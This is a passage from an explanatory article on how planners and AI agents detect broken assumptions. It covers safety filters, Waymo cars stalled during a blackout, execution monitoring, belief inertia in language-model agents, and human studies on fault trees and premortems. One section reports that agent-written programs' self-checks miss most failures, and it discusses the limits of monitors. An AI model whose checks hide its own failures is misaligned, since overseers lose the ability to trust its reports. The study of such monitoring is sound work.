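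Later methods keep the basic design. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to make the prediction sets smaller and, like KnowNo, calibrates on the worst step of each mission. A model that scores the right actions higher leaves fewer options above the cut-off, so it asks fewer questions. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), lists work that separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of doubt. The distinction affects what to do next, because only the user can resolve an ambiguous order, while a hard problem may just need more computation. Other work in the survey revises plans against explicit assumptions or, in web agents, combines the uncertainty of single steps with that of the whole run.

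### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A robot arm pulling a block from a tower has no time to stop and ask a question. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives such a robot a *safety filter*, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. Earlier filters of this type detected only failures that the world model had learned to recognise. The paper's filter, UNISafe, also treats a predicted future as a failure if the model has had too little training on similar situations.

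The method measures experience with an ensemble of small networks trained to predict the world model's next latent state. Each network predicts a range of outcomes. The uncertainty u is the spread of the pooled predictions minus the average spread of the individual ones. When every network predicts the same wide range, the outcome depends on chance and u is near zero, but u is high when their ranges lie far apart. Conformal prediction sets a limit ε on u using recordings kept out of training. In the simulated tasks, a new run of a familiar kind has at least a 95 percent chance of staying below the limit in 95 percent of its steps.

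Each state then gets a safety margin,

margin = min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

where ℓ is negative for a known failure and κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the step leading to it was too uncertain. The filter also has to look ahead, because a tower can be doomed before any block has fallen. Leaving out a discount used in training, the value of a state s is

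V(s) = min{margin(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

where s′ is the state that follows action a. V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from then on. Suppose a push leads to a state with a margin of 0.2, but every way of continuing from there passes through a margin of −0.3 or lower. The push then has a value of at most −0.3, and the filter replaces it with the fallback, the action that leads to the highest value. If one continuation never drops below 0.15, the value is 0.15, and a filter that requires more than 0.1 lets the push through.

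Taking the minimum also partly addresses a problem Berger and colleagues found, where rollouts drift back to familiar states and disagreement falls as the error grows. If one step exceeds the limit, the whole rollout counts as a failure, however familiar the later states look. Seo and colleagues saw a similar drift with a simulated car that steers at constant speed. When the model predicted the car entering an area missing from its data, the next predicted frame showed the car in a safe spot. A detector that used only the predicted state, not the action that led to it, rated 44 percent of unsafe states as safe.

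That figure was 5 percent with the full method, although none of the 1,000 training runs entered the forbidden area. Seo and colleagues raised and lowered the limit by 0.3 and found that the result depends heavily on it.

| Limit on uncertainty | Safe states rated unsafe | Unsafe states rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 15% | 3% |
| Calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| 0.3 higher | 1% | 56% |

In this test, setting the limit too high is much worse than setting it too low. Calibration found a good value, but it uses only familiar data, so it keeps false alarms down without guaranteeing how many unfamiliar dangers the filter catches.

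In the next test, a simulated robot arm tried to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The last two columns of the table show the results under this section's scoring, which gives 10 points for a success and 0 for a run that times out, and subtracts either 10 or 90 for a failure.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Average score, failure loses 10 | Average score, failure loses 90 |
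|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 1.7 | −31.1 |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 3.8 | −20.2 |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 5.2 | −10.8 |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 3.6 | −10.8 |

The cruder measure doesn't separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, so the filter overrides 51 percent of actions instead of 38 percent. It prevents a few more failures but leaves many more runs unfinished. When a failure loses 10 points, this more cautious version scores lower. The two versions tie when a failure loses 90 points, and the more cautious one scores higher above that. But at 90 points, a robot that stays switched off scores 0 and outscores them all, so neither filter makes this arm suitable for a job where failures are that serious.

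Seo and colleagues also trained a controller with a penalty for uncertain predictions. On its own, this controller failed in 63 percent of runs. Adding the filter reduced failures to 26 percent, but successes rose only from 36 to 41 percent, and a third of the runs timed out.

Researchers used a real robot arm playing Jenga to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8 percent of the replays with UNISafe and 82 percent with the filter that accounted only for recorded failures. This is strong evidence that UNISafe prevents collapses in a familiar tower, but the blocks were always arranged in the same way. The test also doesn't measure how often the robot would finish a turn, so a filter that kept the arm from moving at all would have scored even better.

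### When the fallback is unfamiliar too

The fallback action also comes from the world model, so in a strange enough situation it may be no better than the action it replaces. Seo and colleagues warn that the filter can then act at random or make things worse. They therefore have the robot halt and ask for a person if the fallback action's uncertainty is also above the limit.

In the Jenga setup, a scene very different from the training data triggered a halt, but a block of a new colour didn't, because the model's predictions stayed reliable. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with examples and give no rates for missed or needless halts. The check also depends on disagreement rising as predictions get worse. On the slippery floor that Khan and Šiljak tested, an ensemble's predictions agreed more as its error grew, so a similar filter might well rate both the planned action and the fallback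 as familiar there.

Halting can be the last fallback only if standing still is safe and someone is free to help. A robot arm above a table can usually wait for help, but a car in the middle of a junction can't wait for long.

### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also send remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed. The company had introduced these requests during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

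Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble, and over the day they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. At about 5 pm the requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though it notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

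City records show that some of the other stops delayed emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended the service, because cancelling new rides didn't clear the cars already in the road.

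If only one car asks and the answer comes quickly, the wait is a few seconds, so asking makes sense even when the car's confidence is high. Asking makes less sense when many cars do it at once and the wait grows. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute, and after an hour a new request waits 12 minutes. This raises c in the formula above, so the threshold for proceeding without an answer should fall. The cars' rule for asking did not include the queue. It is hard to say how far the threshold should have fallen, because a wrong decision at a dark junction can kill someone. A better fallback, such as pulling over to the kerb, would have made waiting less harmful without requiring any car to take more risk.

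Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that poor handling of the queue made the delays worse, and points out that some of the stuck cars were blocking others. He adds that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't be classed as able to handle its own failures. Two days after the power cut, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had not explained why the cars stayed stuck for so long. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That fits the timeline, since the cars coped until requests came in faster than the staff could handle them.

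Waymo has since set up an alert for surges in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the missing information at once and reduces the number of requests. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. The company would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote operator handles, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge the staff could now handle.

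Floods caused a similar problem in November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams during a storm because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Five days later, with more storms forecast for Thanksgiving, Waymo paused service in advance (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Riders had to find other transport, but the company declined to operate before any car could get stuck.

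## Watching for broken assumptions while the plan runs

Once the van is on the road, the planner gets observations, which no simulation could give it because they depend on the bridge itself and not on the records. *Execution monitoring* means comparing what happens during a plan with what the plan predicted or required. It can catch errors that ensemble disagreement misses. For example, a robot on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor might have noticed its prediction errors if it had compared each prediction with the next camera image.

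### Measuring a surprise

Before each step, the planner stores what it expects to observe and how much that quantity normally varies. Afterwards it calculates

z = (observed − predicted) / standard deviation

Suppose the planner predicts that a leg of the trip will take 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2, and it takes 27. The leg ran 7 minutes over the prediction, or 3.5 standard deviations. If travel times follow a normal distribution, a delay of at least that size happens by chance in about one in 4,300 legs, which is good reason to suspect that one of the planner's premises is wrong.

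The right threshold depends on how many checks the planner makes. A fleet that drives 50 legs a day would get about one false alarm a day with a threshold of 2 standard deviations, and about one every 15 days with a threshold of 3. Real traffic produces more extreme delays than a normal distribution, so the true rates would be higher.

Small delays can also add up. If each leg's duration has a standard deviation of 2 minutes and nine legs in a row each take 2 minutes longer than expected, each delay is only 1 standard deviation, but together they total 18 minutes. If the legs vary independently, the total duration has a standard deviation of 2 × √9 = 6 minutes, so the total delay is 3 standard deviations.

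The test works only if the predicted spread is right. The model that treats bridge closures as noise predicts an average trip of 23 minutes with a standard deviation of 13. A 27-minute trip is only 0.3 standard deviations above that average, so the test doesn't flag it.

*A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018) describes surprise-based learning, in which a program adjusts its world model whenever a prediction differs noticeably from what it observes. But a mismatch, such as a late arrival, doesn't show which premise was false or whether the rest of the plan depends on it.

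### Shakey's list of what still has to be true

The robot Shakey had a way to answer the second of those questions. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute worked on this wheeled robot from 1966 to 1972 (*Shakey the Robot*). A program called STRIPS made its plans, and another called PLANEX carried them out. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how PLANEX identified, at every point in a plan, which conditions the remaining steps needed but would not bring about. The paper calls each such set a *kernel*.

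The kernels come from working backwards. Start with the goal, remove whatever the last action adds, put in that action's preconditions, and repeat for the action before it. For the van's three-step plan, this gives:

| Point in the plan | Conditions the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Before loading | van at depot, parcel at depot, bridge open |
| Before crossing | van at depot, parcel in van, bridge open |
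| Before unloading | van at customer, parcel in van |
| Finished | parcel at customer |

After each action, PLANEX checks the rows from the bottom up until it finds one that holds. If a colleague has already loaded the parcel, the second row holds and PLANEX skips the loading step. If news of a closure reaches the records while the van is at the depot, no row holds, and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan before the van leaves. If the bridge closes after the van has crossed, PLANEX continues because the remaining step doesn't need the bridge.

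*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how an earlier version should handle a task when the robot's model contains three errors. The robot has to push three boxes together, but the model has one box in the wrong place, omits another, and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, photographs it and adds it to the model. It then drives to where the first box should be, finds nothing there, and corrects the location. That box is already next to the second one, so PLANEX skips the step that would have pushed them together. The robot then reaches the door, finds it closed, and gets a new plan through two other doors.

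An open door was one of the plan's conditions from the start, and that condition passed every check until the robot reached the door. PLANEX tests a kernel against the robot's own model, so it misses any change that the robot's sensors haven't detected. Similarly, the van's planner would keep confirming "bridge open" by checking the records that contain the error. A kernel is still useful as a list of facts to verify in the world, for instance with a phone call before departure.

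### Looking for the cause before replanning

Replanning can repeat a mistake if the planner hasn't identified the cause. If the planner updates only the van's position when the van reaches the barrier, the records still list the bridge as open, and the new plan routes the van over it again.

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presents ARTUE, an agent that reconsiders its goals when something unexpected happens. It looks for an explanation of the event, then chooses a goal and plans again. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) extends ARTUE to handle unexpected events that it can't explain with its model.

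Their program searches for a history that fits everything it has observed. It can add or remove known types of events, or assume that a starting fact was different, with a penalty of 1 for each change. It can also insert an unknown event, with a penalty of 10, and it chooses the history with the lowest total penalty. If that history contains an unknown event, the program looks for conditions that were present when the event may have happened and absent at other times, then adds a rule to its model. In an example from *The Princess Bride*, it learns that a person standing on certain sandy ground starts to sink. In simulated navigation tasks, agents that learned such rules had lower execution costs on later plans than agents that didn't.

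At the barrier, the program's simplest explanation would be that the bridge was closed from the start. That would be correct if the city closed it last night, but not if the bridge has just lifted for a ship. When the bridge comes down ten minutes later, that explanation is no longer enough, and the program has to add an unknown event. But it builds its rules only from facts already in the model, so it could link the bridge's movements to the tide if the model includes tides, but it couldn't create a new term for ships.

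A planner can keep several explanations open while it acts. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) compares planners that do this with planners that commit to a single repair of a faulty model. Suppose the van has reached the bridge after 10 minutes, and the driver thinks a closure and a passing ship are equally likely. A planner that had already settled on a closure would turn back, which means another 70 minutes of driving. A planner that kept both explanations could consider waiting 10 minutes to see whether the bridge comes down. If it does, the rest of the trip takes 20 minutes, including the wait. If it doesn't, the van has to turn back and the rest takes 80. Waiting therefore averages 50 minutes, and it beats turning back immediately as long as the chance of a ship is above one in six.

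### Comparing an imagined video with the camera's view

Some robots predict a video of what their camera will see along with the actions they plan to take. Usually such a robot carries out a fixed number of actions before it plans again, whatever happens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, added a small network that checks during execution whether the rest of the plan is still good. Its inputs are the instruction, the predicted video, the remaining actions and the camera's current view. It returns a score from 0 to 1, and the robot replans if the score is below 0.5. A check takes only 0.015 seconds because the network reuses predictions the robot has already made.

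A real two-armed robot doing six tasks, such as stacking bowls and clearing a table, succeeded 75.0 percent of the time with these checks, compared with 61.7 percent when it replanned after every 64 actions and 65.8 percent when it replanned after every 16. Compared with replanning every 64 actions, the checks added about 2 seconds to the average task, while replanning every 16 more than doubled the time.

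The benefit was much smaller over 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes, where the success rate was 88.2 percent with the network and 87.4 percent with fixed 64-action plans. Simpler checks that measured only how much the camera image differed from the predicted one did worse than no check, at about 85 percent. A shadow can change many pixels without affecting the task, while a slight slip in the robot's grip makes the task fail but changes few pixels.

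Wang and colleagues also compared the network's outputs with matched simulated runs that continued without checks. Those runs failed in 77.8 percent of cases where the network flagged the plan for replacement and in 31.6 percent of cases where it didn't. A flag is therefore informative, but the absence of one doesn't reliably mean the plan will succeed. The network learned from recorded failures and artificially corrupted actions, which may not cover everything that goes wrong in a real room.

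### When the evidence arrives and the belief stays the same

An observation helps only if the planner uses it. Language-model agents often act without checking the current state, and they can also ignore information the environment gives them without being asked. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that there is a knife on the table, then reasons that it still has to find one.

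They collected 100 such cases from agents trained on simulated household tasks and measured what the agents believed at each point. To do this, they added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history and compared the model's scores for the two answers:

belief = y × [(yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)]

Here y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so a positive value means the belief is correct. Before the action, the average was near zero. After the agents acted but before they saw the result, they held a strong, false expectation. Seeing the result moved their belief only slightly towards the truth, and the average stayed negative. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the history, the average became positive and the agents succeeded more often.

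Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. They chose the cases because the agents had ignored an observation, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

One remedy is to have the agent write down what it expects from an action, compare this with the result, and update a written summary of the situation. Across three sets of simulated tasks, success rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points when a prompt asked for these steps and 10.4 points when the agents also trained on them. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the gain. In one test using DeepSeek V3.2, the method succeeded on 49.8 percent of tasks, while an agent that reflected repeatedly and used more text succeeded on 46.3 percent. However, the model already has the new observation in its input when it writes its "expectation", so the comparison may not be fully independent. The trained agents were also small, with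 at most 3 billion parameters.

### Programs that fail without raising an alarm

An agent can save time and money by writing a program for a recurring task and letting it run alone. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether such programs detect their own failures and call the agent back. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote most of the programs.

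The agents improved their programs over repeated trials in five settings: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, service autoscaling (adding and removing computing capacity as demand changes), and AppWorld (compiling a daily report from several apps). The agents were instructed to write down each assumption their rules relied on, with a check that ran at every step. Outside AppWorld, a check raised an alarm if observations contradicted the assumption at least three times in an episode and more often than they confirmed it.

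Cao and colleagues then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did or delaying an observation. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote nearly all the changes. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half its original score. Its checks counted as missing the failure if they raised an alarm in fewer than half the episodes.

The table compares Codex's checks with two outside monitors. The *outcome rule* raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number. The *general monitor* learns the normal ranges of the recorded variables from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when a run goes outside those ranges.

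| Setting | Failures | Missed by Codex's checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | – | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In one Seaquest program, a correct check missed a failure. The player steers a submarine to rescue divers, and the check tested whether touching a diver added one to the number aboard. After the change, divers swam away and the submarine never touched one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and the program raised no alarm in any of its ten episodes.

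The outcome rule's miss rates are low partly because its threshold is almost the same as the definition of failure. They still show that the programs could have caught most failures in three settings by counting their own successes. AppWorld has no entry for the outcome rule because a program there can't observe whether its report is correct.

Methods that missed fewer failures often raised more false alarms. The general monitor raised an alarm in 40 to 69 percent of cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. In Craftax, it did so in every such case and on 68 percent of days with no change. The outcome rule raised an alarm for at most 11 percent of working programs. In Seaquest, Codex's checks did badly on both missed failures and false alarms. They raised an alarm in 21 percent of unchanged episodes, and the program was failing in only 81 of the 159 changed cases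 where they raised one.

The miss rates are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. The 95 percent interval for the miss rate of Codex's checks is 32 to 71 percent in Seaquest and 13 to 91 percent in Kangaroo. The AppWorld result is more certain, since 16 new programs missed 95 percent of 112 failures.

Codex could repair most of the failures that its programs had not reported. The researchers called it back for every failure in three settings without telling it what had changed. Of the failures that raised no alarm, including those of programs written without checks, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld.

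To measure the effect of undetected changes, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day Seaquest runs in which the environment changed before day 4. Programs that never requested repair achieved 35 percent of their normal total. Using the programs' own checks to trigger repair raised this to 46 percent, and using the general monitor raised it to 81 percent. With the programs' own checks, replacing Codex with a perfect repairer would have added only 1 percentage point. Part of the gap between the checks and the monitor came from a limit of one repair per run, which false alarms had often used up before the environment changed.

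### What the checks are for

Codex wrote much better checks when Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that the program would run alone, that the environment might change without notice, and that only a failed check could call the agent back. They had predicted that the new checks would still miss at least 30 percent of failures in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld.

| Author of the programs | Setting | Missed with standard instructions | Missed with purpose explained |
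|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Seaquest | 69% | 6% |
| Codex | AppWorld | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AppWorld | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | AppWorld | 51% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | AppWorld | 86% | 100% |

In Seaquest, every new Codex program included a deadline for progress, such as completing the next delivery of divers within a set time. Without those deadlines, the new checks would have missed 70 percent of failures, the same as before. In AppWorld, the programs obtained the same information in two ways and compared the results, for instance by filtering a full list themselves and also requesting a filtered one from the app. The new checks added few false alarms. In Seaquest, alarms in unchanged episodes rose from 6 to 10 percent, and in AppWorld there were none on unchanged days.

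The three open models gained little or nothing. Mistral's low figure with standard instructions is misleading, because half of those programs raised an alarm every day whether or not anything had changed. Better alarms would also help Mistral and Gemma less in service autoscaling, because their repairs there rarely worked. Even the general monitor raised the value of their ten-day runs by less than 10 points.

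When the researchers told Codex to monitor everything, recording every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of unchanged episodes.

### Broken assumptions that cause no surprise in time

A monitor can detect only failures that affect what it records. Cao and colleagues give the limit as

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

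where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how much the monitor's records differ between healthy and failing runs, from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation. If the customer has moved away, the van still takes 20 minutes to reach the old address. A monitor that records only driving times gets the same data as on a successful day, so TV is 0 and no choice of threshold will help. A customer's signature would reveal the failure. An agent that breaks a rule nobody told it about is in the same position, because everything it expected to happen does happen.

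In other cases the records do differ, but only after the planner has lost its better options. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't help the van, because nothing unusual is detectable before the barrier. The planner needs an earlier observation, such as a traffic camera image checked before the junction where the ring road branches off.

A false assumption can also keep the planner from collecting evidence against it. Suppose the city reopens the bridge but the records still list it as closed. The planner sends the van by the ring road every day, and every trip takes the predicted 35 minutes. These trips confirm the model's estimate for the ring road but don't test the entry for the bridge, so the van can lose 15 minutes a day indefinitely without any prediction failing. To find the error, someone has to check the bridge even though the deliveries are running as planned.

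## How people check premises and hold back

A human dispatcher who trusts the records will also send the van to a closed bridge. People overlook missing facts, and organisations have created routines to compensate. Human performance is therefore a fairer standard for a planner than that of a reasoner who never misses anything.

### A car that won't start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as a leak from a nuclear waste store, and a forgotten branch makes the estimate too low. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on whether people notice missing branches.

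One group of students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees without three of the named branches. Everyone then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

The first shortened tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students with the full tree attributed 39 percent of failures to those three causes and 7.8 percent to "all other problems", so students who allowed for the missing causes would have attributed 46.8 percent to "all other problems". They attributed 14 percent. Most of the missing share went to the branches that remained, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent.

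The last column of the table shows how much of the missing share people moved to "other", compared with the 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full tree.

| Group | People | Given to "other" | Due to "other" | Missing share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first shortened tree | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students, second shortened tree | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, first shortened tree | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

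The instructions had warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, so the students knew the list was incomplete. They also had a place to record their doubt, but still gave it far too little weight. KnowNo's option E, "an option not listed here", could fail in the same way. A second experiment repeated the result and also found that people with a shortened tree thought the car less likely to fail at all, which is a worse problem for risk estimates.

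Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing share and the students moved 16 percent, although the groups of mechanics were too small to put much weight on the difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

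In *Fault Trees*, the 2012 reprint of their original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that splitting a branch of a fault tree in two made it seem more important, while adding detail within the branches made little difference.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the neglect. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main ones. Such trust would make the students' answers partly reasonable. It follows the same convention that lets a solver of McCarthy's river puzzle ignore leaks and bridges.

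Asking people to think harder doesn't always help. In the 2000 study, people asked to list more causes of failure gave "other" a smaller share than those asked for fewer. The longer list was harder to produce, and people who knew little about the subject apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. Those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.

### Half the arguments, slightly more confidence

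In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) withheld facts from people making a decision. They recruited 1,261 people in the United States online and asked them to read about a school whose water supply was drying up, then recommend whether it should merge with another school or stay separate.

The 252 people in the control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Another 503 read only the arguments for merging and the neutral fact, and 506 read only the arguments for staying separate and the neutral fact.

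In the control group, 55 percent recommended a merger, compared with about 88 percent of people who had read only the arguments for it and about 23 percent of those who had read only the arguments against. Yet people with four of the seven pieces of information rated their information as just as adequate as people with all seven did (a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent interval from −0.021 to 0.022). They also felt just as competent to decide and were more confident in their recommendation (0.71 compared with 0.65).

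That last result makes sense if confidence depends on how well the known facts agree. The control group had to weigh conflicting arguments, but the experimenters gave the other two groups arguments for only one side. The van's dispatcher is in a similar position when every record lists the bridge as open.

One objection is that the participants had no way of knowing about the missing arguments, so naturally they felt well informed. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this limitation but reply that people are often in the same position in real life. The measure of adequacy is also rather broad, because it asked whether the information was relevant, believable and trustworthy as well as sufficient. Good arguments don't become less believable when others are missing. Still, an article that gives three benefits of a merger and no drawbacks is conspicuously one-sided, and a reader could have wondered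 about the other side. When asked directly whether they still had questions, all groups answered near the middle of the scale. They had some doubts, but about as many after reading all the arguments as after reading half of them.

The missing arguments did have an effect on the participants who later read them in a second article. About two thirds kept their original recommendation, but confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67, and the group's overall recommendations became indistinguishable from the control group's. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would hold more firmly. However, the school was fictional, and no participant had a stake in it. An earlier experiment by the same team, also about merging schools, gave similar results.

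People also overrate what they know even when nobody has hidden information from them. Slovic and colleagues asked 66 people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on being right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 were right 73 percent of the time, and those given at a million to one or more were right 90 percent of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration reduced this overconfidence only somewhat. Slovic and colleagues think a key reason for it is that people don't realise how shaky the assumptions behind their knowledge are.

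Experts did no better in one case. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But engineers trained in the same methods aren't independent, and they can share an error, as the members of an ensemble can.

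### Imagining that the plan has failed

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a way to bring out doubts about a project before it starts. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

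In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

Like any simulation, a premortem can only bring out what the participants already know. But each participant knows different things. Here, one knew about the laptops and others knew the shortcut. A planner that simulates alone can draw only on its own information.

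The evidence usually cited for premortems is weaker than it is made out to be. Klein writes that a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". In *The premortem*, a review of the research, Collins points out that participants gave about 30 percent more reasons, but the experiment didn't measure the quality of those reasons. A dispatcher who lists 13 reasons for a late parcel instead of 10 gains nothing if the extra three are far-fetched.

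Several experiments show that premortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed, reduce confidence in the plan. In one that Collins describes, Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose again, and it rose most in the premortem group. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar drop with 53 students and a plan for responding to a security breach. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no difference in confidence between those who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

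Lower confidence is useful only if it changes the right decisions. The van should take the bridge whenever the chance that it is open exceeds 75 percent. Suppose a dispatcher is 95 percent sure every morning that the bridge is open. If a premortem lowers that to 85 percent, the van still takes the bridge every day. If the premortem lowers it to 70 percent, the van takes the ring road every day. With a bridge that closes one day in twenty, this raises the average trip from 23 minutes to 35. A general loss of confidence therefore either has no effect or makes the trips longer on average. The premortem helps if someone says the bridge might be closed and the dispatcher then makes the 2-minute call.

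*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) tested whether imagining failure leads people to act on it. Across four studies, 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding, and they blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as research or revising a prediction. Some outside causes, such as a closed bridge, are well worth checking, but if the imagined cause is bad luck, there is nothing to check.

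The most favorable evidence in Collins's review comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Bischoff and a colleague, who recruited 101 experienced program managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel judged that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and made more useful changes to the plan. The case was based on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at anticipating the surprises that had occurred in it. These results are much closer to what a planner needs than a count of reasons, although 101 people make at most 25 teams.

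A little evidence also links premortems to better performance. In timed field exercises with 52 Army cadets, teams that held a premortem committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach than teams that used a standard military review. They took no longer to plan and carry out the exercise. It isn't clear how well this result from short exercises applies to projects that last years.

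### Writing down what a judgement depends on

Intelligence analysts often judge what a foreign government will do from evidence that is incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading. One common precaution is the *key assumptions check*, in which the analyst writes down the conclusion, lists everything that must be true for it to hold, and asks what supports each item and what would disprove it. Assumptions without support become questions for further intelligence gathering.

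The idea is much like the kernels that PLANEX computed for the robot Shakey, except that a person has to supply the list. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Heuer (1999) argues that analysts are more likely to think of alternative interpretations if they go through the elements of a problem one by one than if they wait for alternatives to occur to them. He recommends simple lists, for example of relevant variables, early warning signs and possible outcomes.

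This advice is sensible, but that doesn't show that it makes forecasts more accurate. The fault-tree results also suggest that people treat a list as more complete than it is, so an analyst who has carefully tested eight listed assumptions may give too little thought to a ninth that was left out. The check works best on false premises that someone has stated. Finding an omitted premise depends on the analyst's knowledge of the subject, just as finding omissions in the fault tree depended on what the mechanics knew.

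### Surgical checklists

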